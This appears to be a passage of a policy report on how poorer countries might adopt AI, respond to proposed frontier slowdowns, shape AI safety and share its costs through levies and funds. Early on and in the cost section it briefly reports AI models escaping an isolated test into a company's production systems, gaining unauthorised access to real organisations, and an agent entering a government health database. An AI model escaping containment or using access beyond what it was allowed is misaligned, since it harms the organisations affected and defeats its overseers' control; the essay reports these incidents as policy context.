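Adoption costs less than industrial policy but is still expensive. Danish reports that 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries, and cites an estimate that closing the digital divide by 2030 would cost $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Grigorian's advice therefore suits a country like India, where many firms could start using AI soon, better than it suits Burundi. It also doesn't solve the problem of dependence, because a country that only uses AI still relies on foreign suppliers to maintain access and keep prices acceptable. The Kigali signatories wanted their own computing power partly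 for sovereignty, which a calculation of costs alone leaves out.

### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up. The Indian journalist MK reports in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new "commitments" from the companies' leaders.

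The proposals followed a series of security failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

Official bodies in poorer countries mostly kept focusing on access. In May, BRICS foreign ministers had already stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, as The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reported. The leaders' September declaration recognised AI risks but, according to MK, included no restraints on frontier development. At the same summit, Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. On 27 October,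 representatives of the BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

A country can support wider access whether or not it wants slower frontier AI development, so these statements are not a refusal to slow down. Diplomats usually settle most of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive, so the September text may have been settled too early to address the companies' proposals. The parliamentarians had six weeks to consider the proposals, but they don't set their governments' foreign policy.

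MK's commentary in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer* took a clearer position: India should start negotiations with the United States, China and any other countries at the frontier, aiming for a temporary slowdown that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and agreed capability thresholds would trigger more testing or a halt. MK shared the worry about incumbents, warning that a pause alone "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy", and therefore wanted India to demand wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems in return. This is one journalist's opinion, not Indian policy. MK complains that the Indian government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

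### Would a slower frontier delay cheaper models?

Most uses of AI in development don't need a frontier model, so slower progress on frontier models might do poorer countries very little harm. But today's cheap models can do things that only frontier models could do a few years ago, so a pause in frontier work might eventually hold back the cheap models too.

The answer depends on timing. A clinic can start using a tool once a cheap enough model exists and the clinic has the electricity, connection and staff to run it, so the later of those two dates decides when it starts. Let *A* be the number of years until the cheap model arrives if nobody pauses, *R* the number of years until the clinic is ready, and *P* the length of the pause. If the tool needs an ability that no model has yet, the pause delays the clinic by:

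max(*A* + *P*, *R*) − max(*A*, *R*)

The pause does not delay an ability that a frontier model already has, as long as engineers keep making that ability cheaper. The table uses invented dates and assumes a one-year pause starting now, with cheap models trailing the frontier by a year.

| What the tool needs | Cheap model arrives without a pause | Clinic is ready | Delay caused by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
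| An ability that cheap models have | Now | In 3 years | None |
| An ability that only frontier models have | In 1 year | Now | None |
| An ability that no model has | In 3 years | Now | 1 year |
| An ability that no model has | In 3 years | In 3½ years | 6 months |
| An ability that no model has | In 3 years | In 5 years | None |

People who expect little delay assume that prices will keep falling during a pause. Companies that can't compete on capability might compete on price, and their engineers could spend the year making existing models cheaper to run. People who expect a real delay can answer that a pause would protect the leading companies from new competitors and might discourage investment in data centres, both of which could keep prices up. The second row of the table would then also show a delay.

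They also disagree about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt them. Developers can't recall a model once they've published it, so a clinic that has a copy can keep using it through any pause. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and if the larger ones stop improving, the small ones will eventually catch up and stop improving too. A slowdown agreement might also restrict the publication of new models, because its members couldn't control what others did with them. Such a restriction would affect poorer countries much sooner than the pause itself would.

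How quickly new tools spread probably matters most. If they reach a country within months, as the pessimistic answer assumes, progress at the frontier determines when people there benefit, but it matters much less to a clinic that has to wait years for electricity. The World Bank finds that weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions constrain adoption across regions, which puts many clinics in low-income countries in the first or last row of the table. Hospitals and software firms in India or Brazil are more likely to be ready early, so they would lose more from a pause.

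A pause confined to frontier training would therefore do little harm to the poorest countries in the near term, and might help them keep up. In August 2026, the World Bank warned developing countries that they had only a narrow window to embrace AI (Fitzgerald, 2026). If the window is narrow because the leaders are moving fast, a pause would keep it open longer. The argument for access is much stronger against limits on open-weight models, chip sales or market entry, which could take away tools that people in poorer countries are ready to use now.

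## The case for poorer countries to act on frontier risks now

A government that wants AI tools soon can also prepare for the dangers of frontier systems. Several researchers, many of them African, want poorer countries to start preparing now, because they think these countries have some influence over frontier AI and much to lose from it.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that research on preventing an AI catastrophe overlooked countries that could influence the outcome, such as India, Brazil and Singapore. That research had dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe. The overlooked countries might host the computers that train frontier models, adapt models that others publish, supply human feedback for training, and shape international rules. Singapore is a high-income country, so the case for LMICs rests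 mostly on India.

### Hosting computers and adapting open models

A government has authority over the computers on its territory. By 2023, India's government had built 18 supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. By then, Amazon and Microsoft had also each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there. Abungu and colleagues took 10 megawatts as roughly the minimum needed to train the most capable models. They suggested that host countries require operators to report large training runs, check who their customers are and let inspectors in.

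Investment in India has continued. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) cites reports that technology companies committed billions of dollars during India's AI summit in February 2026, and that India signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains. That fits the 2023 paper's assumption that India would keep its access to the best chips. But the standard for a frontier data centre has also risen. If the performance of the leading systems kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it is about 20 times higher in 2026 than in 2023, so a site that qualified then may be far too small now. The case for hosting is therefore stronger for India, but not for Kenya. Even in India, an American developer that disliked the inspections could train its models elsewhere, and Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation would probably be the main constraint on American companies.

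India might also build frontier models of its own. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that India has to do frontier research as well as adopt AI, because foreign suppliers might stop selling to it.

Adapting an open model takes much less computing power. Developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Researchers made the chatbot Vicuna in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 rated its answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. Stricter tests showed that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style better than its abilities, although a later model, Orca, did better by learning from explanations as well as answers. Abungu and colleagues worried that somebody could fine-tune a future open model into one that was just as capable but less safe. Many people in India have the skills to fine-tune models. Indian developers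 contributed 24% of the AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 14% from the United States, according to a 2022 index.

This concern has grown since 2023, because companies have kept publishing capable models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) names DeepSeek's reasoning models and Meta's Llama among those that other countries may come to depend on. But people can fine-tune a model almost anywhere, so poorer countries share the duty to address this risk with everyone else and gain no special influence from it. Abungu and colleagues proposed that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models should assess the risks and report them to a government agency. They concede that effective agencies have "never been a strong suit" of most of these countries, but reply that India and Singapore manage to enforce their tax laws. That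 comparison is generous, because a tax inspector can check a return against bank records, while someone who fine-tunes a model on a rented foreign server may leave no record at home.

### Workers who supply human feedback

Many developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models helpful and harmless. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices and uses its predictions to reward the first model for good answers. Some people who do this kind of labelling work are in poorer countries. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, employed workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, and reportedly paid those in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day.

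Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support for the workers, and tax the contractors more heavily. Besides helping the workers, these measures would make feedback more expensive and so make highly capable AI harder to build.

The weakest of their arguments concerns human feedback. If human feedback makes up 1% of the cost of developing a model, doubling its price would add only 1% to the total, and a contractor could avoid even that by moving the work to a country with lower wages. Human feedback is also a safety method, so a company that cut back on it might end up with a less safe model.

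Those who made this argument accepted that rich companies might simply pay, and that the argument could "dissolve" if other methods replaced human raters. AI has since taken over some of the rating. By December 2024, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) listed feedback from AI systems beside human feedback as one of the most advanced alignment methods. With AI feedback, people write a set of principles and a model does the comparing. The workers still have a good claim to better pay and support, but their work gives their governments little power over frontier AI.

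### Votes in international bodies

Poorer countries have changed international rules before. A 1994 trade agreement required every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread, African governments and their allies argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001, WTO members confirmed in Doha that a government could license the manufacture of a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003, they let countries without drug factories import the copies. India also led developing countries in the 2015 Paris climate talks, which produced an agreement that sets higher expectations for rich countries.

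In both cases, though, poorer countries won more freedom or lighter duties for themselves. A treaty on frontier AI would be a much bigger demand, because powerful states would have to accept limits on their own companies. Nuclear diplomacy is a closer comparison. Abungu and colleagues credit the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mainly of developing countries, with making the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process fairer, but the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises all still have their weapons.

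Abungu and colleagues also warned that influence could work against safety. If governments came to believe that highly capable AI was essential for development, they might support weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract developers. Three years later, the prediction about international rules looks correct. The Kigali and BRICS declarations put access and growth first. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues describe in *For People, Planet, and Progress* how the focus of the global AI summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to real-world impact in New Delhi in 2026. Poorer countries weren't the only cause of this shift, since the agenda had already broadened in Seoul and Paris.

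### Six reasons to care about highly capable AI

The 2024 paper, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, focuses on what might happen to these countries rather than what they can do. It defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and estimates that they will arrive within five to ten years of its publication. It excludes China and Singapore from the Global South, so its argument fits LMICs better than the 2023 paper's does. It gives six reasons for concern.

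| Feared outcome | Existing weakness | How highly capable AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher economy | Dependence on cheap labour | Foreign companies automate the work and take it home |
| Deadlier wars | Frequent armed conflict | Foreign backers and smugglers supply autonomous weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Weak courts and regulators | AI agents watch and threaten dissidents around the clock |
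| Mass manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Systems that know their users well win their confidence |
| Cultural subordination | Little presence in training data | Western norms spread through tools that everybody uses |
| Mass death | None particular to these countries | Systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival |

The authors doubt that governments can do much about these dangers at home. People can get around a national block on a model by using a virtual private network, and the computers that run the model may be abroad. So they want governments to act while developers are still building the systems. They recommend expert study groups specifically on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address it, and coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments.

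This probably underrates domestic action. A government that can't keep a model out can still secure its power grid, train its election officials to deal with faked recordings, and help call centre workers find other jobs. Dictatorship is harder to guard against, because the government that receives the study group's advice may be the one that wants the surveillance. The paper therefore looks to researchers and civil society as well. Domestic measures would indeed do little to reduce the danger of mass death. Reducing it depends on whether outsiders can influence the developers.

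### Safety as a condition of lasting adoption

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that countries need safety and security to keep the benefits of AI, because people will stop using technology they don't trust and investors prefer stable rules. This argument should appeal to governments that put access to AI first.

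Their example of trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone. They say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users, but give little evidence that these caused its success. The large network of Safaricom, the mobile operator that launched it, and the shortage of bank branches could also explain much of the growth. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom launch M-PESA in 2007, years before the country had mobile-money regulations, but required it to keep customers' money in a trust account. The case therefore suggests that one well-chosen safeguard can be enough to start with, and a supporter of rapid adoption could cite it just as easily.

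The other example is the Bataan nuclear power station in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced commercial power. Wiaterek and colleagues use it to show what happens when a country imports technology without addressing local risks, such as limited engineering capacity or a hazardous environment. Safety was certainly a factor, since the plant stands near a dormant volcano. But the government abandoned it amid allegations of bribery over the contract in 1986, the year President Ferdinand Marcos fell from power and the Chernobyl disaster occurred. Bataan shows that safety doubts are expensive when they arise after construction more clearly than it shows that neglecting safety caused the failure.

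Wiaterek and colleagues also observe that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, people will adopt AI without new safety measures, and the case for those measures has to be that people would lose that trust after a serious failure. The Atlantic Council gives the example of a system that advises farmers, which may perform well on average and still give confident but wrong advice in extreme weather. Suppose its advice raises a harvest by 15% in nine years out of ten and destroys it in the tenth. The average harvest is 3.5% higher, but a family without savings may lose its farm in the bad year, and the neighbours will probably stop following the system's advice.

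That is a good reason to test farming software before relying on it, but a much weaker reason to work on loss of control, because the farmer's trust depends on the tool in use rather than on what happens inside a frontier laboratory. The point about investors has firmer support. In Lokshin's trade model, a lack of trust could cancel a country's cost advantage in selling computing power.

### A five-point plan for Africa

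Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, set out the most concrete programme. It has five parts:

1. Governments would base AI safety policy on human rights, giving priority to the people most vulnerable to harm and involving affected communities in decisions.
2. An African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
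3. Schools, universities and civil society groups would teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio, using tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. The African Union would hold an annual forum on AI safety and security for its 55 members, with a mandate of at least ten years.

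The institute and the forum would address frontier risks most directly. An African institute could find failures that testers in London or Washington would miss, such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Oromo. The forum would publish a yearly report on incidents, draft model laws and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the continent.

The early warning system needs more care. Segun and colleagues report that activists fear the authorities in Zimbabwe and Uganda will misuse facial recognition cameras. The same governments could misuse a system that scans messages for inflammatory content, so the fourth part of the plan could undermine the first unless someone independent runs the system.

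When the plan appeared in August 2025, Africa had no AI safety institute, although Kenya belonged to the international network of such institutes. The plan gives no budget, host country or opening date for the institute it proposes. The forum had more to build on, because the African Union's continental AI strategy already called for an annual safety conference and the Union had appointed experts to advise it on AI, peace and security.

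### Whether the effort is worth it

A ministry with four AI specialists has to choose what they work on. If two of them spend a year studying loss of control, they can't check the diagnostic software that the country's hospitals are about to buy. The 2024 paper acknowledges the shortage of money and expertise, and the 2023 paper doesn't claim that AI catastrophe is obviously the most important problem to work on.

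Countries can each pay less by sharing the cost. If a continental institute cost $11 million a year, each of the African Union's 55 members would pay $200,000 on average, far less than each would need for an institute of its own. Some of the work also protects against other threats. A team that responds to cyberattacks, for example, is useful whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent launched the attack.

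Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, makes a more fundamental objection about middle powers, which in AI Chatham House defines as countries that can't compete with the United States and China but want to influence the technology. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026, argues that they can't steer frontier development and damage themselves by trying. The European Union made the most serious attempt with its AI Act, but has repeatedly delayed enforcement, and Leicht expects American companies to ask their government for help whenever a rule becomes a burden. He sees no way the United States would let a UN agreement dictate its AI policy. He also thinks safety advocates lose credibility at home when they ask a government to use its limited bargaining power on a benefit for the whole world, which is another example of the free-rider problem.

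Leicht wants these advocates to start from the national interest by helping governments build defences against misuse, protect their economies from losing income to foreign AI companies, and plan for very powerful AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht writes mainly about rich countries. Kenya has even less leverage than the European Union, and less money for the defences he recommends. Several replies to him also depend on resources that most poorer countries lack. Chatham House suggests that chip manufacturing, affordable energy or leadership in regulation can give a country influence. Few poorer countries make advanced chips, and cheap electricity gives only a small advantage, as Lokshin found. Forethought, a research group, proposes that middle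 powers demand access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and later use the strength they gain to secure guarantees against domination. India has enough customers to make such a demand, unlike Burundi. Leicht has since proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models. Reed reports that Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than eight times the planned Africa AI Fund.

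Poorer countries can more realistically influence frontier AI development through evidence than through threats. A developer may fix a fault that an African institute has documented, even if no African government could have forced it to, and public evidence of danger might make the states racing to build frontier AI more cautious. Producing this evidence requires skilled testers and access to the models.

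Leicht and the African researchers therefore disagree less than they seem to. His defences against misuse resemble the early warning system, and his national strategies resemble the 2024 paper's study groups. They disagree mainly about loss of control, where national defences might fail and pressure on the builders might be the only remedy. A government that takes this danger seriously has a selfish reason to join a coalition, since its own people would be among the dead. Its support would make only a small difference, but a vote or a signature takes little effort. Assigning half of its AI specialists to the subject is a much larger commitment, and a low-income country would probably do better to leave that work to a shared institute and have its own staff check the systems it is about to deploy.

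## The case that those who build frontier AI should carry the cost

Some critics think the companies and countries that create the danger should pay for efforts such as a shared African safety institute. In their view, calling safety a global public good makes it too easy to divide the cost among everyone.

### A public good with a known polluter

Suppose a factory poisons a river that ten villages use. Clean water would be a public good for the villages, but that doesn't mean they should help pay for the factory's filter.

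The same problem arises with AI. In the earlier example of one large and nine small countries, each small country paid about 0.8 when the cost of testing was divided in proportion to benefit. If the large country's companies had created the danger, the small countries would pay nothing under a polluter-pays rule. Such a rule can also make development safer, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

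Some AI harms have an obvious source. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Responsibility is harder to assign when a criminal adapts an open model, because the developer, the criminal and perhaps the company that rented out the computers all contributed.

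Blomquist and colleagues accept that framing AI safety as a public good could dilute accountability. They think it reasonable to hold leading developers and states responsible for safety, which gives outsiders a clear moral argument for demanding action from them. That argument is weaker if everyone is responsible. They also worry that companies might do less safety research if they had to share their safety advances while still paying for them.

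### The lessons critics draw from climate and vaccines

Postcolonial critics of climate governance argue that international rules can look neutral while protecting the interests of the countries that wrote them, for example by imposing the same duty on every country for a problem that a few created. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the Global North has used more than three times its share of the emissions the atmosphere can safely absorb, while the poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. They also cite an account of the Paris climate talks in which powerful states pushed to weaken binding duties that mattered to small, vulnerable states.

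An AI treaty could repeat this pattern by requiring every country to test each advanced model before allowing its use. The United States already has people who can do that, but Malawi would have to hire testers or go without the models. No such treaty exists, and most international commitments on AI are voluntary, so for now the critique is mainly a warning about how to design a future treaty.

The third criticism comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world must consider any vaccine a global public good, and the medical charity MSF used the same phrase, as Developing Economics' *The use and abuse of the phrase global public good* (2020) records. Some critics objected that only eradicating the disease, as happened with smallpox, would be a public good. Doses would still be excludable even if they were given away, according to BMJ's *Can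 covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (2021), just as food is at a food bank that turns nobody away.

Nivedita Saksena's objection, in a 2021 paper that Blomquist and colleagues cite, was about justice. The theory of public goods explains why markets supply too little of something and implies that governments should pay for more. Saksena argued that this makes the state a buyer and puts the whole duty on governments, without placing any duty on patent owners or changing the trade rules that protect them. The theory also assumes there is enough supply for those who can pay, but vaccines were scarce, partly because patent owners controlled who could make them. By September 2020, countries with 13% of the world's people had bought more than half of the expected supply. Saksena's main questions were who had a claim to the scarce doses and who had the power to withhold them, which a theory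 of market failure doesn't address.

This is a good criticism of the theory, but weaker evidence that the label did harm. Saksena wrote when regulators were only beginning to approve vaccines, too early to judge the results. Governments also never adopted the label for vaccines themselves. More than 100 governments sponsored the label for a 2020 World Health Assembly resolution, but the final text applied it only to "extensive immunization".

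Saksena's argument applies well to chips, model access and expert testers, which are scarce or easy to withhold, but less well to published safety research, which is neither. It also raises the question of compensation, which the public-goods framing leaves out. If an AI agent shuts down a Kenyan hospital, more money for testing may prevent another attack, but it would not compensate the patients already harmed.

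### Shared aims and unequal burdens

Most of this criticism is compatible with calling safety a public good, because the term describes who benefits and leaves open who should pay. Everyone in a town wants to prevent fires, but a fireworks factory has to buy sprinklers while a household needs only a smoke alarm. Blomquist and colleagues similarly want broad cooperation that doesn't reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states.

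Climate law calls this arrangement "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share the duty to protect the climate, but those that caused more of the problem, or can pay more, owe more. Developing countries had feared that limits on emissions would stop them industrialising, and the principle entered the UN climate convention in 1992.

Under the UN climate convention, every member agreed to act, but a listed group of industrialised countries had to take the lead in cutting emissions. The richest of them, on a second list, also had to help pay developing countries' costs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, which together amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and China, which had no limit, became the world's largest emitter within about a decade. The Paris Agreement of 2015 therefore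 required every country to set its own target, but still required developed countries to provide money.

In 2009, developed countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that sum in 2022. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage would give no basis for liability or compensation. The principle therefore commits rich countries to help, but it doesn't give communities harmed by climate change a right to sue them.

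A similar duty in AI may have a legal basis. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that closing the AI divide is a duty of cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rather than charity. They would judge any arrangement by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in setting standards and whether it builds capacity. China is a party to the covenant, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it, so the duty doesn't bind the country with the most frontier developers.

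### What would take the place of past emissions

The case for charging AI developers depends mostly on what they are doing now, which could be measured by compute, revenue or the risk they create. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, but computing power used then, or even in 2020, does no comparable damage today. A model can't cause new accidents once its developer has withdrawn it and nobody else has a copy. Early training did give today's leaders an advantage, but that isn't a harm they caused.

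In a hypothetical example, three companies have to fund a safety budget of $1 billion a year. Company A is the largest. Company B trains large models but earns much less from them. Company C is a small firm that publishes its models for anyone to adapt and does little testing. A disaster would cost the same whichever company caused it.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 60% | 30% | 10% |
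| Annual revenue | $80 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of causing a disaster this year | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| **Payment by compute** | $600 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| **Payment by revenue** | $800 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| **Payment by risk** | $300 million | $400 million | $300 million |

Company A would pay the most if payments were based on revenue, and Company B would if they were based on risk. Company C would pay six times as much under the risk measure as under the revenue measure, and the risk-based payment would take 6% of its income. The risk measure follows the polluter-pays principle most closely, but if Company C is Indian, it is also the measure that costs a developing country's company the most.

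Revenue is the easiest basis to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities, and it reflects what they can afford. But a company that gives away a dangerous model would pay little. Compute is fairly easy to count, since large training runs need many chips, but two companies can use the same amount and differ greatly in how careful they are. Risk is the fairest basis in principle, but nobody can measure it reliably, and counting past incidents is a poor substitute. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but such a count depends on what people notice and record, and is little help in estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet.

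The choice of measure also affects how much each country would pay. If countries divided the $1 billion by where the largest known AI clusters are, the United States would pay $750 million, China $150 million and everyone else $100 million. If they divided it by the number of notable models produced in 2025, the United States would pay about $550 million, China $330 million and the rest $120 million. China might refuse to pay at all, as the climate convention treats it as a developing country with no duty to finance others. Countries could avoid fixed lists of who pays by charging any developer above a certain level of compute or revenue, wherever it is based.

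### Liability and levies

Liability makes a developer pay after its system has caused harm. A victim usually has to prove that they were harmed, that a particular system caused the harm, and that the developer was careless, which may require the developer's own records. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Under either rule, the victim needs a court that can hear the case and make a foreign company pay. A small clinic in Malawi could have a good claim against a Californian developer and still be unable to afford the lawsuit.

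Shipping law deals with several of these problems. Under treaties on oil pollution, a tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance. If the owner's payment isn't enough, a fund pays the victims, using contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. AI developers could finance a similar fund, and the clinic could then claim from it without suing anybody.

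Liability has less effect on the largest risks. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and nobody could collect compensation after human extinction. Governments have also been cautious about imposing liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, although new EU product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026.

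A levy collects money before anything goes wrong. Governments would choose what to base the levy on, such as compute or revenue, and set a threshold that spares small firms. They would then set a rate and decide who spends the money. A levy can pay for testing and incident response teams in countries that could never win a lawsuit. But a levy gives developers no extra reason to be careful unless the rate falls for safer companies.

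The main obstacle is political. Most frontier companies are American. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poorer countries can tax AI sales at home. Kenya began taxing digital services in 2021, at a rate of 1.5%. But if Kenyans spent $20 million a year on foreign AI services, that rate would raise only $300,000.

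### The UN's voluntary options

In a July 2025 report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, Guterres asked for donations to a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion (UN, 2025). The fund would mainly help countries with little computing power, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. Over two to four years, it would pay for a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models. If the money were divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN considers especially vulnerable, each would get between $11 million and $33 million.

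The report sets out several sources of money:

- **Transaction contributions.** Large technology platforms would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- **Bonds.** Donor governments would sign long-term pledges, and investors would advance the money.
- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel debts if the debtor country spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.
- **Loans alongside grants.** Development banks would lend money to add to the fund's own.
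- **Help in kind.** Companies and universities would offer computing power, training or data.

Raising $1 billion a year from the first source would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions, depending on the rate. The UN compares this source with the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. Governments such as France's made that charge compulsory, while the technology platforms could stop donating at any time.

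Bonds mostly make money available sooner rather than add to it. They nearly doubled the funds of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the first five years it used them, but only because donors had made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. A debt swap gives relief, but the debtor still has to find the money for AI, and its creditor may have had no part in building the technology. None of these options makes frontier developers pay because of the risks they create. The fund would also pay for general AI capacity, only some of which is safety work.

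### Sharing income or access

Benefit sharing would give countries that don't build frontier AI a share of its earnings or access to the systems. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. Making this promise costs a company little, because it would pay only if it became enormously rich. But if the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1 trillion, so the clause wouldn't pay for safety work now.

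Some people argue that poorer countries are owed a share because of what they have contributed. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, asks the panel to work out how much value AI companies take from developing countries' data, how those countries could keep more of it, and who bears the costs of building AI infrastructure. A country could make this claim even if frontier AI turned out to be perfectly safe. But the share is hard to calculate because a model learns from a vast number of texts and images, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of the income it earns comes from, say, the texts in Swahili.

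*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlined four international institutions, including a Frontier AI Collaborative to share access to advanced AI. This partnership between governments and companies would develop AI systems or acquire them from others, and distribute them to countries that lacked them. Gavi does something similar with vaccines. A health ministry might use a leading model at a price it could afford, without training one itself.

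Ho and colleagues recognised that spreading powerful systems could also spread dangerous abilities, so the Collaborative might have to withhold some of them. They also doubted that access alone would be enough where people lack electricity, internet connections or training. Free use of a foreign model may also leave a country more dependent on the company that supplied it, whereas a country can spend income on whatever it needs most, including its own safety testers.

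### What donors had funded by late 2026

Governments and companies have announced large sums for AI in poorer countries, but some of the largest are targets.

| Initiative | Sum | Purpose | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (2025) | $60 billion | AI development in Africa | Target |
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | Basic AI capacity | Target |
| Current AI (2025) | $400 million | AI in the public interest | Initial pledges from governments, charities and companies |
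| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | More than $100 million | Access and skills in developing countries | Pledges from American technology companies |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | More than $10 million | Safety research | Initial pledges from frontier developers and charities |

Only the smallest initiative is specifically for safety research. The UN warned in 2025 that several recent funding announcements didn't clearly identify where the money would come from. It also noted that even if the African fund covered its whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the new initiatives.

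Guterres gave the $3 billion target for the Global Fund in New Delhi in February 2026 and said it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). In July, he was still preparing his recommendations for the fund, although more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The UN's *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the commitment to finance AI capacity, lists only one completed milestone, the submission of the 2025 report.

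Participants at a November 2026 summit on AI safety in Barbados called for more investment and for regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no sums for either. It is unclear whether anyone has paid into the Global Fund. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

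### The ozone fund and COVAX

Two earlier funds show what can make such an arrangement work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Its Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs developing countries face in replacing them. COVAX bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines, mainly for poorer countries.

| | Multilateral Fund | COVAX |
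|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 1991 | 2020 to 2023 |
| Money | $240 million for 1991–1993, rising to $965 million for 2024–2026 | More than $10 billion for poorer countries |
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, on a scale based on their UN dues | Voluntary donors, while richer members bought their own doses |
| Goal | Help developing countries phase out the chemicals | Deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 |
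| Result | The world has phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals | 1 billion doses by mid-January 2022 and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |

COVAX spent more money in much less time, and Gavi, which helped to run it, estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths. But it took about two years longer than planned to deliver its doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. The ozone fund came much closer to its goal, but it had decades to work and cheap substitutes for most of the chemicals.

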